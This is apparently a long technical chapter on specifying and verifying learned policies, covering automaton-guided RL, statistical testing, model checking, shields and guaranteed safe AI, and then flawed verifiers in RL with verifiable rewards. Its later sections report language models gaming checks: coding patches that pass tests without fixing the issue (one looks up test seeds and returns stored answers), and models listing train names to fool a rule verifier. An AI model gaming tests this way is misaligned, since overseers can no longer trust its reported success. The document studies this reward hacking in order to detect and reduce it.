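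Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, introduced DiRL to deal with this by planning over the specification. DiRL first turns a SPECTRL formula into a graph. Each node stands for a region of the environment, and each edge is a subtask: to get from one region to the next while staying safe. A run satisfies the formula exactly when it follows a path from the start node to a final node. DiRL trains a separate neural network for each edge it explores, estimates how often that network succeeds, and looks for the path with the highest product of success rates. Suppose the rates are as follows:

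| Route | First subtask | Second subtask | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → C₁ → B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| A → C₂ → B | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |

DiRL chooses the first route although its first subtask is harder.

The order of training matters because a network for the second subtask must be trained from the places where the robot will actually arrive. DiRL therefore works outwards from the start, like Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, and uses the best path found so far to generate realistic starting points for the next subtask. The resulting policy may not be the best overall, because the first network learns to reach C₁ as reliably as possible and gets no extra reward for arriving at the side nearest B.

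DiRL outperformed earlier methods, including QRM, on long navigation tasks, and it learned a simulated pick-and-place task with fewer than 400,000 samples. The graph also helps people diagnose failures because, unlike a single score for the whole formula, a success rate for each subtask shows where the robot gets stuck.

### Specifications too coarse to learn from

A correct specification can still give the learner too little guidance. Suppose the formula requires the robot to pass through a middle room on its way to the goal, and part of that room is a pit the robot can't climb out of. A robot that falls into the pit has completed the first subtask by reaching the room, but it can never complete the second.

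*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a method that looks for subtasks with low success rates and tries to repair them using the robot's runs. It tries four kinds of refinement in turn, beginning with small changes to regions and ending with changes to the graph. The first can shrink a target region or enlarge an area to avoid. Ambadkar and colleagues built a test problem for each refinement.

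| Refinement | Problem in the test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the target region | Part of the goal region is a trap | 15% | 85% |
| Enlarge the area to avoid | The shortest route uses a dangerous narrow passage | 30% | 75% |
| Add a waypoint | The route crosses several rooms | 20% | 90% |
| Shrink the starting region | The goal is out of reach from some starting points | 40% | 80% |
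| Add another route | The direct path is blocked | 0% on the direct path | Succeeds by the new route |

If the robot really begins at the starting points in the fourth test, part of that gain comes from no longer counting the hard cases.

In a larger test with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from almost 0% to about 60%. When the team randomised the layout, the rate rose from about 20% to about 60%, and average training time grew from about 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec did not help LSTS, the method from *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which divides its training among many subtasks at once. LSTS never succeeded at three of the subtasks, so AutoSpec had no successful runs to compute a refinement from.

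Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies a refined specification also satisfies the original. The warehouse manager approved "the middle room" and would struggle to review its replacement, a region that the program computed from places the robot reached. Because of the proof, the manager doesn't have to approve the new version. The refinement may still not help, and no method can be guaranteed to find a workable one in every case, because the general problem is undecidable.

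### Training without an automaton

All these methods need an automaton or a graph, which can be very large for a long formula. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, train a neural network, the predictor, to replace it. The predictor takes the run so far and estimates the probability that the current policy will satisfy the specification. A second network, the actor, chooses actions using the environment's state and the predictor's internal features. A program still has to check whether each run satisfied the specification, but it can do that without building an automaton.

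Progress through the task changes the chance of success. A robot in the aisle that has already been to the shelf is more likely to finish the round trip than one that hasn't, so an accurate predictor must give the two cases different predictions. Brozovich and colleagues prove that the features can replace the automaton's state if the predictor's error is at most e and the chances of success from any two automaton states differ by more than 4e. This condition is hard to meet early in training, when the robot almost always fails whatever the automaton's state.

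They used a simulated four-legged robot to compare the method with CyclER and LCER, which both use the automaton. The robot had to keep visiting two landmarks, respond to a third by going to a fourth, and avoid a danger area and a second robot.

| Method | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-Predictor | 0.0905 | 0.0027 |
| CyclER | 0.0724 | 0.0216 |
| LCER | 0.0566 | 0.0328 |

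Each method had only five training runs, and Actor-Predictor's lead over CyclER is smaller than CyclER's standard deviation. Actor-Predictor also took the longest to converge, because it received no intermediate rewards.

Actor-Predictor's advantage was clearer on a task that no finite automaton can express, in which the agent must perform one errand any number of times and then a second errand the same number of times. In four of its five training runs, Actor-Predictor learned to do each errand nine times, and in the fifth it learned to do each only once. CyclER, which used an automaton that needed 137 states to count only to 15, learned to do each errand twice.

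With Actor-Predictor, people can still read the specification, but they can't directly read the robot's estimate of its progress, as they could with an automaton. The predictor's features do contain this information, since a simple classifier could recover the true automaton state from them more than 99% of the time on two robot tasks and 94% of the time on the counting task. But training that classifier required the true states, which an engineer would use this method to avoid computing.

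### Formulas the agent has not seen before

Training a new policy for every formula takes a lot of compute, and a warehouse manager may want a different round trip each morning. Several methods therefore train one policy on many formulas and give it new ones later. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik et al., 2026) compared five of these methods on a grid of letters, a navigation task with coloured zones and a simulated robot arm. The table shows success rates on formulas like those used in training and, after the arrow, on unfamiliar, often longer ones.

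| Method | Letters | Zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

LTL2Action, which did worst, gives the policy an encoding of the whole remaining formula. GenZ-LTL, which did best, gives it only the current subgoal and what to avoid on the way there, so a long unfamiliar formula becomes a series of short familiar ones. GenZ-LTL comes from the same research group as the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful, but its lead is large and appears in all three environments. The benchmark supplies correct labels at every step, so these results don't account for the labelling errors that a real robot would have.

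Endless tasks with safety rules were harder. When agents had to keep visiting certain zones forever without entering others, GCRL-LTL broke the safety rule in 46% of runs and DeepLTL in 34%. Both methods avoid actions whose estimated risk exceeds a manually set threshold, and Guo and colleagues attribute the violations to this approach. GenZ-LTL treats the rule as a hard constraint during training but still broke it in 4% of runs, although the formula allows no violations.

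## Checking the trained policy against the specification

GenZ-LTL's violations show that training a policy on a formula does not guarantee that the policy satisfies it. Training stops when the budget runs out, and no step in it certifies the final policy.

The return a policy earns in training is weak evidence at best. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a score that is never above zero for a run that violates the specification. If no run can score more than U\*, a policy's average score is at most U\* times its probability of satisfying the specification, so

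P(satisfied) ≥ average score / U\*.

A policy that averages 60 out of a possible 100 must therefore satisfy the specification at least 60% of the time. But the bound can be very loose. For example, a policy that always satisfies the specification but averages 10 gets a bound of only 10%. To learn more, an engineer has to examine the finished policy.

### Testing

The simplest check is to freeze the policy, run it many times, and have a program evaluate the formula on each log. Suppose the warehouse robot completes n independent trips without a failure. If its true probability of satisfying the formula were below 0.99, the chance of such a clean record would be below 0.99ⁿ. Keeping that chance to 5% requires

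0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

If a policy completes 299 test runs without violating the specification, we can claim with 95% confidence that the policy satisfies it at least 99% of the time. The confidence level means that a policy with a satisfaction rate below 99% would pass this test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that a policy that passes has a 95% probability of meeting the 99% threshold.

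| Satisfaction to support | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.9999% | about 3 million |

A robot that makes 100 trips a day and satisfies the formula on 99% of them fails about once a day. A manager who said "never" presumably wants the last row, which would take about 82 years to check on the real floor at that pace.

These numbers apply only if no run fails. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any number of failures. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability lies within

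√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed share of successes. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, this takes 18,445 runs. If the true probability is exactly at the required threshold, no finite number of runs will settle the question.

The calculation also assumes that nobody changes or selects the policy using the test results. An engineer who tests twenty policies, each of which satisfies the specification just under 99% of the time, has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass. The runs must also be independent and resemble the conditions in which the robot will work, so three hundred trips on a quiet Sunday are weak evidence of how it will perform on a busy Monday morning.

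Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a system can change the conditions it operates in. For example, other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that a million miles without intervention shows that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is a little generous, because a car with exactly that rate would drive a million miles without intervention about 37% of the time.

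### Computing the probability exactly

If the engineer knows the environment's transition probabilities, probabilistic model checking can calculate the probability of satisfaction without sampling any runs. It uses the product of environment and automaton from the previous section, with the policy choosing the actions.

Suppose the robot is in the aisle, and at each step its policy leads to one of three results. It slips more often on the way back because it is carrying a load.

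| Product state | Reaches the next stop | Stays in the aisle | Slips into the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle, Outbound | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Aisle, Returning | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

After reaching the shelf, the robot goes back into the aisle, and after reaching the dock it parks there for good. Let x be the probability of success from the first product state and y the probability from the second. Entering the zone contributes nothing, so

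y = 0.50 + 0.48y, which gives y = 0.50 / 0.52 ≈ 0.962, and

x = 0.50y + 0.49x, which gives x = 0.50y / 0.51 ≈ 0.943.

The policy misses a 95% requirement by less than one percentage point. Just shrinking the margin of error to the size of that gap would take about 34,000 test runs with Hoeffding's inequality. The checker can also compute the highest probability any policy could achieve, by putting the best available action into each equation instead of the policy's own. The engineer can then tell whether the policy was badly trained or the requirement is impossible.

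Model checking can also settle claims about infinite runs. For the waiting policy in the four-state example, the probability x satisfies x = ε + (1 − ε)x, so x = 1 for any ε > 0, however small. But if ε = 0, the robot waits forever and the probability is 0. Although the calculation is exact, its result can depend entirely on whether a tiny probability in the model is correct.

The method needs a list of states, and that list grows quickly. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) warn in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the product can be exponentially larger than the original system. A robot that moves continuously has no finite list of states unless someone divides its positions and speeds into cells.

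### Proofs about neural controllers

Most trained policies are neural networks with continuous inputs, and the most mature tools for checking them examine one decision at a time. The engineer describes a set of inputs, such as every sensor reading within 5 cm of "obstacle straight ahead", and asks whether the network chooses "forward" for any of them. A solver either finds such an input or proves that none exists. This problem is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

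Faster tools calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output. Suppose part of a network computes x − x for a reading x between 0 and 1. The true output is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges gets −1 to 1. If it splits the input range in half and treats each half separately, it gets −0.5 to 0.5. Further splitting narrows the range more, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

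Other tools map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe choice, which helps an engineer decide where to retrain. Marzari and colleagues compare such tools on VCAS, a benchmark for avoiding aircraft collisions. An exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP found 91% of the unsafe region in 13 seconds, and a sampling-based method found about the same share in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

Checking single decisions does not show that a whole trip is safe, because small errors can accumulate. Reachability analysis checks the trip step by step. It starts with the set of all possible initial states and uses the controller and a model of the robot's motion to compute a set that contains every state the robot could be in one step later, then repeats the process. If none of the sets touches the zone, the robot cannot enter it during those steps. Each set is slightly too large, and the excess can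 build up until a set touches the zone even though the robot never would.

Recent examples show how large a system these methods can handle:

- The benchmarks in *Closing the Loop* (2026) have between two and six state variables. In the one with six, a car follows another car, and its controller has five layers of 20 units.
- *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) analysed six linked quadrotor drones with 72 state variables in total. Its bounds on their positions were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. It also analysed a ten-joint arm with 40 state variables.

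Both larger analyses covered 100 steps, which is two seconds of flight for the drones and one second of movement for the arm. At the drones' step length, a 20-minute warehouse trip would take 60,000 steps. Policies with memory are harder still to check, because the tool also has to work out which memory contents can occur.

A barrier function avoids stepping through the whole trip. It gives each state s a number h(s), which is positive in safe states. Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019), in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, use a condition that amounts to

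h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(current state),

where α is between 0 and 1. If h starts positive and α is below 1, then after t steps h is at least (1 − α)ᵗ times its starting value, so it never reaches zero. With α = 0.1 and h as the distance to the zone, the robot may cover at most a tenth of the remaining distance in any step. One inequality, proved for every safe state, therefore covers trips of any length.

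Finding h is difficult. Distance from the zone is not enough for a heavy robot, which may be outside the zone but moving too fast to stop, so h must also account for braking distance. Engineers can train a neural network to serve as h, but then they have to prove the inequality for that network too. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". A barrier function also covers only the clause G ¬zone, which a robot can satisfy by never leaving the dock.

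### Policies that are easier to check

Another option is to replace the network with something simpler. Jothimurugan and colleagues cite two methods from 2018 that do this.

VIPER, by Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy. It runs the tree, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached, and trains a new tree on those actions. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the expected reward. Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning (PIRL), by Abhinav Verma and colleagues, instead searches for a short program, in a language the designer chooses, that behaves like the neural policy.

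A decision tree with 50 leaves divides the state space into 50 boxes and takes one action in each, so a checker must consider 50 cases. A network with 100 ReLU units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree trained with VIPER never loses a toy version of Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart. A person can also read a small tree, but rarely a network.

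How much performance a tree or program loses relative to a neural network depends on the task. VIPER's trees matched the networks they imitated in small games whose inputs were positions and speeds. PIRL's programs drove slower laps than a neural policy in a car-racing simulator, but they steered more smoothly and transferred better to unfamiliar tracks. Trees that split on one variable at a time need many leaves to approximate a diagonal boundary, and splits on single pixels of a camera image would make little sense to a reader. The proof applies only to the tree or program, so the engineer has to deploy that instead of the network.

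### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield leaves the policy unverified and checks each action just before the robot takes it. For a small known environment, a program can build one as follows:

1. Start with every state outside the zone.
2. Remove any state in which every action might lead out of the remaining set, such as one where the robot is too close to the zone and too fast to brake.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

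During a trip, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the robot inside the final set. Every state in the set has at least one such action, so a robot that starts there can always remain there. The policy can be a network of any size, because the argument does not depend on the network's internals.

A shield cannot make the robot finish its task. If the policy keeps choosing the shortcut and the shield keeps blocking it, the robot may sit at the edge of the zone until its battery runs out. The engineer still has to test or verify F shelf and F G dock, and must do so with the shield on, because the shield changes what the policy does. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small environments with discrete states.

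Li and colleagues use barrier functions for the same purpose in continuous movement. In their 2019 experiment, one robot arm grilled a sausage and prepared a hot dog, and a second robot served it. They wrote both tasks in a temporal logic for finite runs. The serving robot must eventually serve, but not before it detects both a hot dog and a customer. They wrote general facts in the same logic, such as that a gripper cannot be open and closed at once, and a program removes transitions that these facts rule out.

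The program turns each formula into an automaton. The automaton's ordinary transitions supply the rewards, and its transitions into trap states, from which the robot can no longer complete the task, become constraints on movement. At each step, a solver finds the smallest correction to the policy's action that satisfies the constraints.

With the filter on, the robots stayed within their safety limits throughout training. Without it, they gradually learned from penalties to avoid violations, but still committed them while learning. The filter also raised the final success rates, partly because violations no longer ended training episodes early. Because the policy takes the automaton's state as an input, Li and colleagues could test each stage separately. They traced slow progress at the grill switch to a reward that came only when the switch flipped.

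Li and colleagues write that they "did not formally verify the learned policy". They tested each version in 30 trials, and even 30 successes would show only that the success rate is above about 90%, at 95% confidence. The safety filter assumes linear dynamics, and the policy plans a path for the gripper without considering the rest of the arm, so safety on the real robot depends on how closely it follows that path. The cooking automaton has 22 states and 43 transitions, and larger tasks could produce much larger automata. Li and colleagues describe the language as "very similar to plain English", but the experiments by Siu and colleagues give good reason to doubt that this similarity shows how well people understand it.

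### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to much more capable AI systems. They call their approach "guaranteed safe AI" and build it from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the modellers do not know.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
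- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The verifier can check each output the network proposes instead of the network itself, so the network doesn't need to be interpretable. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1. They consider only the top three levels strong enough, and verifiers at those levels all quantify either what remains unchecked or the risk of failure.

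Critics respond that the main problem lies outside the verifier. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal has only "moved it around a bit", since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He adds that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal tools to analyze directly.

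Andrew Dickson makes a similar case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers proved properties of the onboard software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites one analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Biological systems are even harder to verify. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, whereas predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person could require simulating trillions of cells for years.

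Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be sound without being exact. In the warehouse, the model could allow for a worker moving in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, rather than predict where the worker will step. The verifier would then check that the robot is safe in every case. For the virus, Ammann proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which is a much smaller problem than simulating a body. However, this check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

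Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup controller if observations stop matching the model. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still recover over the next couple of steps, which makes the proof considerably shorter. A commenter on the post objected that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The objection seems to me logically wrong, but fair as a complaint about the name.

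 The guarantee holds only while the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it still is.

Longer tasks require more accurate models. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the 60,000-step warehouse trip, an error rate of one in a million gives about 94%, less than 299 clean test runs would support. Reaching 99% requires an error rate of about one in six million. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research on learning models with a measurable error, the kind of number this calculation requires.

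Both sides accept that the approach does not suit everything. Ammann considers it a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and a better fit for electrical grids and supply chains. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that in theirs the assumptions are at least explicit. This helps anyone auditing a system, but the assumptions may still be false.

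The largest attempt to put the idea into practice, a £59 million programme backed by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved away from physical systems for now. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second round of cyber-physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove software and hardware secure. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to the critics' objections. The harder claim, about physical systems, still lacks a large demonstration.

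Finding proofs is also becoming less of an obstacle. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because general models would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proof search scales up. This is close to what Hatfield-Dodds said about where the difficulty lies.

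### What every result takes for granted

Every method in this section gives a result relative to a model, a set of labels and a formula. Suppose the engineer has a complete proof that the robot's policy satisfies F shelf ∧ F G dock ∧ G ¬zone. Someone then leaves a pallet in the aisle, and the robot steers around it through the zone. The proof is still valid, but only for a model without the pallet. It also doesn't rule out the swinging arm, which the labels can miss, or the nine-hour trip, which the formula allows.

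Testing on the real floor is a partial exception because it needs no model of how the robot moves. It still relies on the labels and the formula, and on future conditions resembling the tested ones. Some physical tests are worth running even after a proof, because a single unexpected failure can show that the model behind the proof is wrong, though a clean set of runs cannot confirm a one-in-a-million failure rate.

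The engineer should store each result with the exact versions of the policy, floor plan, labelling code and formula that it covers. If the manager moves a shelf or the robot gets a longer arm, the old result does not cover the changed system, and someone has to repeat the check.

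## Specifying by executable tests

Researchers usually specify a language model's task with a plain-language request and a program that checks the result, and hardly ever with a temporal formula. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model using the program's output as the reward. The program, or verifier, may compare a final answer with an answer key, run code against tests or check a formal proof. In some projects, the verifier is another language model. The verifier usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

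Such a reward is verifiable in the sense used so far, but the checker can still be wrong. A checker that compares text will reject 0.5 if the answer key has 1/2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one study, four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted from 54% to 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

### How training uses the verdict

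A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same task and compares them with one another. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two answers out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing answer gets about −0.6. Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

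A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. GRPO reinforces a false positive as strongly as a correct answer in the same group, since both have a reward of 1.

Random verifier errors mostly weaken the reward signal. Suppose a verifier rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. Correct answers then receive 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so correct answers still receive more, but the difference is 0.6 instead of 1. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 5% to 72% on a maths benchmark, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed, so a higher average reward for correct answers doesn't guarantee that training will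 work. Real verifiers also rarely err at random, because a faulty test makes the same mistake every time.

### One task, two documents

Many coding tasks come from GitHub, where programmers report a problem in an "issue" and other programmers fix it. The fix usually includes new tests. In training, the agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests. It earns a reward of 1 if the new tests pass and the relevant old ones still do. The reward therefore depends on the hidden tests rather than on the issue that people read.

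Most collections include a task if the developers' own fix passes the tests and the original code fails them. This shows that a fix can earn the reward, but not that every correct fix will or that incorrect fixes won't. The similar check in the pipeline for agents that operate software through its graphical interface has the same limits.

One task concerns moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. According to the issue, removing a permission that doesn't exist should raise a certain error, but moto raises none. The hidden test also requires the error message to be "No policy is associated with the given resource." The issue doesn't include that wording, so an agent can raise the right error and still fail.

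### Tests that reject correct fixes

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training collection of this kind. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared each assertion (a single check within a test) with the issue. If either model flagged an assertion, both wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the developers' fix in the flagged detail, then ran the tests on it. The team counted an error only when the tests rejected an alternative that was also a reasonable reading of the issue.

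Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 1,091 (55%) had at least one such error. About half of these tasks tested behaviour that the issue did not ask for. Others relied on unspecified interfaces, exact wording or arbitrary design choices.

Whether a reading is reasonable is a matter of judgement. One issue reports a bug with zero-dimensional arrays and illustrates its cause with a plain integer. The hidden test also includes an integer, so a fix that handles only arrays fails. One model rated that fix reasonable and the other didn't. Two members of the team judged 45 flagged assertions without knowing the models' verdicts, and agreed that 33 tested something that neither the issue nor the code specified. The true share of faulty tasks may therefore be somewhat below 55%.

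Because of these errors, a task that a model never solves may have a faulty test rather than be too hard. In a sample of 512 tasks, the model about to be trained failed all eight attempts at 77. Of these 77, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Trainers often drop never-solved tasks because they seem too hard, but this prevents little harm, since every advantage is zero when every attempt fails. It also leaves in the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, which supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts it learned from.

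One issue in the pandas data library, for example, calls for a warning when a program uses an outdated kind of input, but doesn't give the wording. The hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning. The two that reproduced the developers' sentence passed, and four others failed only because of their wording. Training therefore favoured reproducing a sentence that the model may have memorised from the published code.

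Zhang and colleagues repaired such tasks by changing the issue and, with one exception, left the tests alone. For the moto task, they added one requirement specifying the error message. The model solved the original task in none of eight attempts and the repaired one in seven. Such repairs make the issue match what the tests check, but they can also give away part of the solution. In another repaired task, the new requirement names the function that the test calls, which shows the agent where the fix belongs. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the team's checks, so the team removed most faulty tasks instead.

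### Tests that accept wrong fixes

The same team collected 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests of audited tasks. They counted a patch as wrong if both AI models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this rule, 26% of the passing patches were wrong. One of these ignored an option that the original code had handled correctly. The team could not determine whether another 37% were correct, and the rule misses incomplete fixes that break nothing else.

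In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had an AI model read the issue, the tests and part of the developers' fix, then write patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then compared each passing patch with the developers' fix on further inputs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the fix in 22.4% of 49 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share was 57.8%, or 32.0% if the attacker could not see the developers' fix. The share therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also includes some harmless differences. With Sonnet 5.5, a patch behaved differently on an input mentioned in the issue in 21.8% of tasks.

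Comparing behaviour also prevents correct patches from being counted as bad. Three further tasks accepted a patch from Sonnet 4 that looked bad but was the correct fix. Without this check, the rate would have been 28.6%, close to the figure several later papers cite.

Rajan examined ordinary training data, namely patches that had passed their tests and so entered the training set of an existing coding agent. Among 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, a model reviewer classified 6.9% as wrong. The share in a second training set was 5.4%. One patch checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a prepared table.

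Auditors disagree widely about what counts as wrong. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 passing runs from five coding benchmarks and found that 34.4% violated the stated task. On DeepSWE, one of the five, it rejected 43.5% of passing runs. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from the same benchmark and confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. The two audits covered different models and runs, and they also used different rules for confirming a fault. Both required a test that the reference passes and the rejected patch fails, so most of the disagreement is about what the instructions require, which no test can settle.

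Adding better tests is also difficult. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the bad patches, and 61.9% of the tests with a clear result failed on the developers' own fix. Some had a wrong import path, and one asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour. A model judge then assessed whether each test would block its target patch, and it was right in 31 of the 61 cases that Rajan could check by running the test. A later version of the process, which runs every new test on both the developers' fix and the bad patch, produced working tests for 290 of 324 bad patches.

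### What faulty tests do to a trained model

An audit can show that a reward is wrong without showing that the error matters. SWE-Gym therefore trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on different sets of 512 tasks, three times per set, and tested each trained model on two benchmarks that share no code with the training tasks.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
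| None (model before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests against wrong fixes | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on audited tasks beat training on the original ones by 2.4 and 2.7 points on the two benchmarks. Scores from individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but averaged over both, every run on audited tasks improved more than every run on the original ones. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired issue, so the gain mainly shows the benefit of replacing faulty tasks, not of repairing them.

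The extra tests against wrong fixes made no detectable difference. They lowered the reward during training by about 13 points on the tasks they covered, but applying them afterwards to patches from the earlier runs on those tasks lowered the reward by about as much, so the model had hardly changed its behaviour. This is only weak evidence that false positives are harmless, because the new tests caught just a quarter of them. The two benchmarks also accept some wrong patches, so they could miss an improvement.

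Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested false positives more directly and fixed the analysis plan before the data existed. The training tasks were 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection. One copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per exercise. Another copy had to pass about a hundred automatically generated tests instead. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison five times.

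After 400 training steps, the model trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new exercises than the model trained on the weak tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The weak tests had raised the training reward by 8.37 points without a matching change in ability. Zhang also checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests. About 48% were wrong, and the rest included correct programs that the stronger tests rejected by mistake. Two other small models gave broadly similar results. In a follow-up of 800 steps, the share of falsely rewarded programs didn't grow, although the results for one of the two models were too noisy to rule out a modest rise.

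### A rule about trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found much more damage on a different kind of task. The model reads descriptions of trains and must state a rule for which ones go east. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The answer "train0 goes east" explains nothing, but it labels both trains correctly, so a verifier that checks only the labels accepts it.

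Helff and colleagues detect this shortcut with isomorphic testing. They rename the trains and cars, keep the colours and other properties, and run the same answer on the renamed version.

| Answer | Original trains | Renamed trains |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Pass | Pass |
| train0 goes east | Pass | Fail |
| A train goes east if it has no blue car | Pass | Pass |

The list fails because, after renaming, no train is called train0. Renaming exposes answers that depend on names, but as the last row (added here) shows, only more examples could distinguish the red-car rule from the blue-car rule.

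Some shortcuts were hard to see. GPT-5 once wrote an answer in the form of a general rule: a train goes east if it has any of several cars, each identified by name. A person skimming the output could easily mistake it for a real rule.

To test whether the verifier causes the behaviour, the team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the weak verifier and one with a stricter verifier. With the weak verifier, the reward and the renamed-train score rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The team reports one run for each verifier, but the difference is large.

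### Why the results differ

The type of error probably explains most of the disagreement. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated this factor in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training models on sums with decimals and changing only the verifier. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

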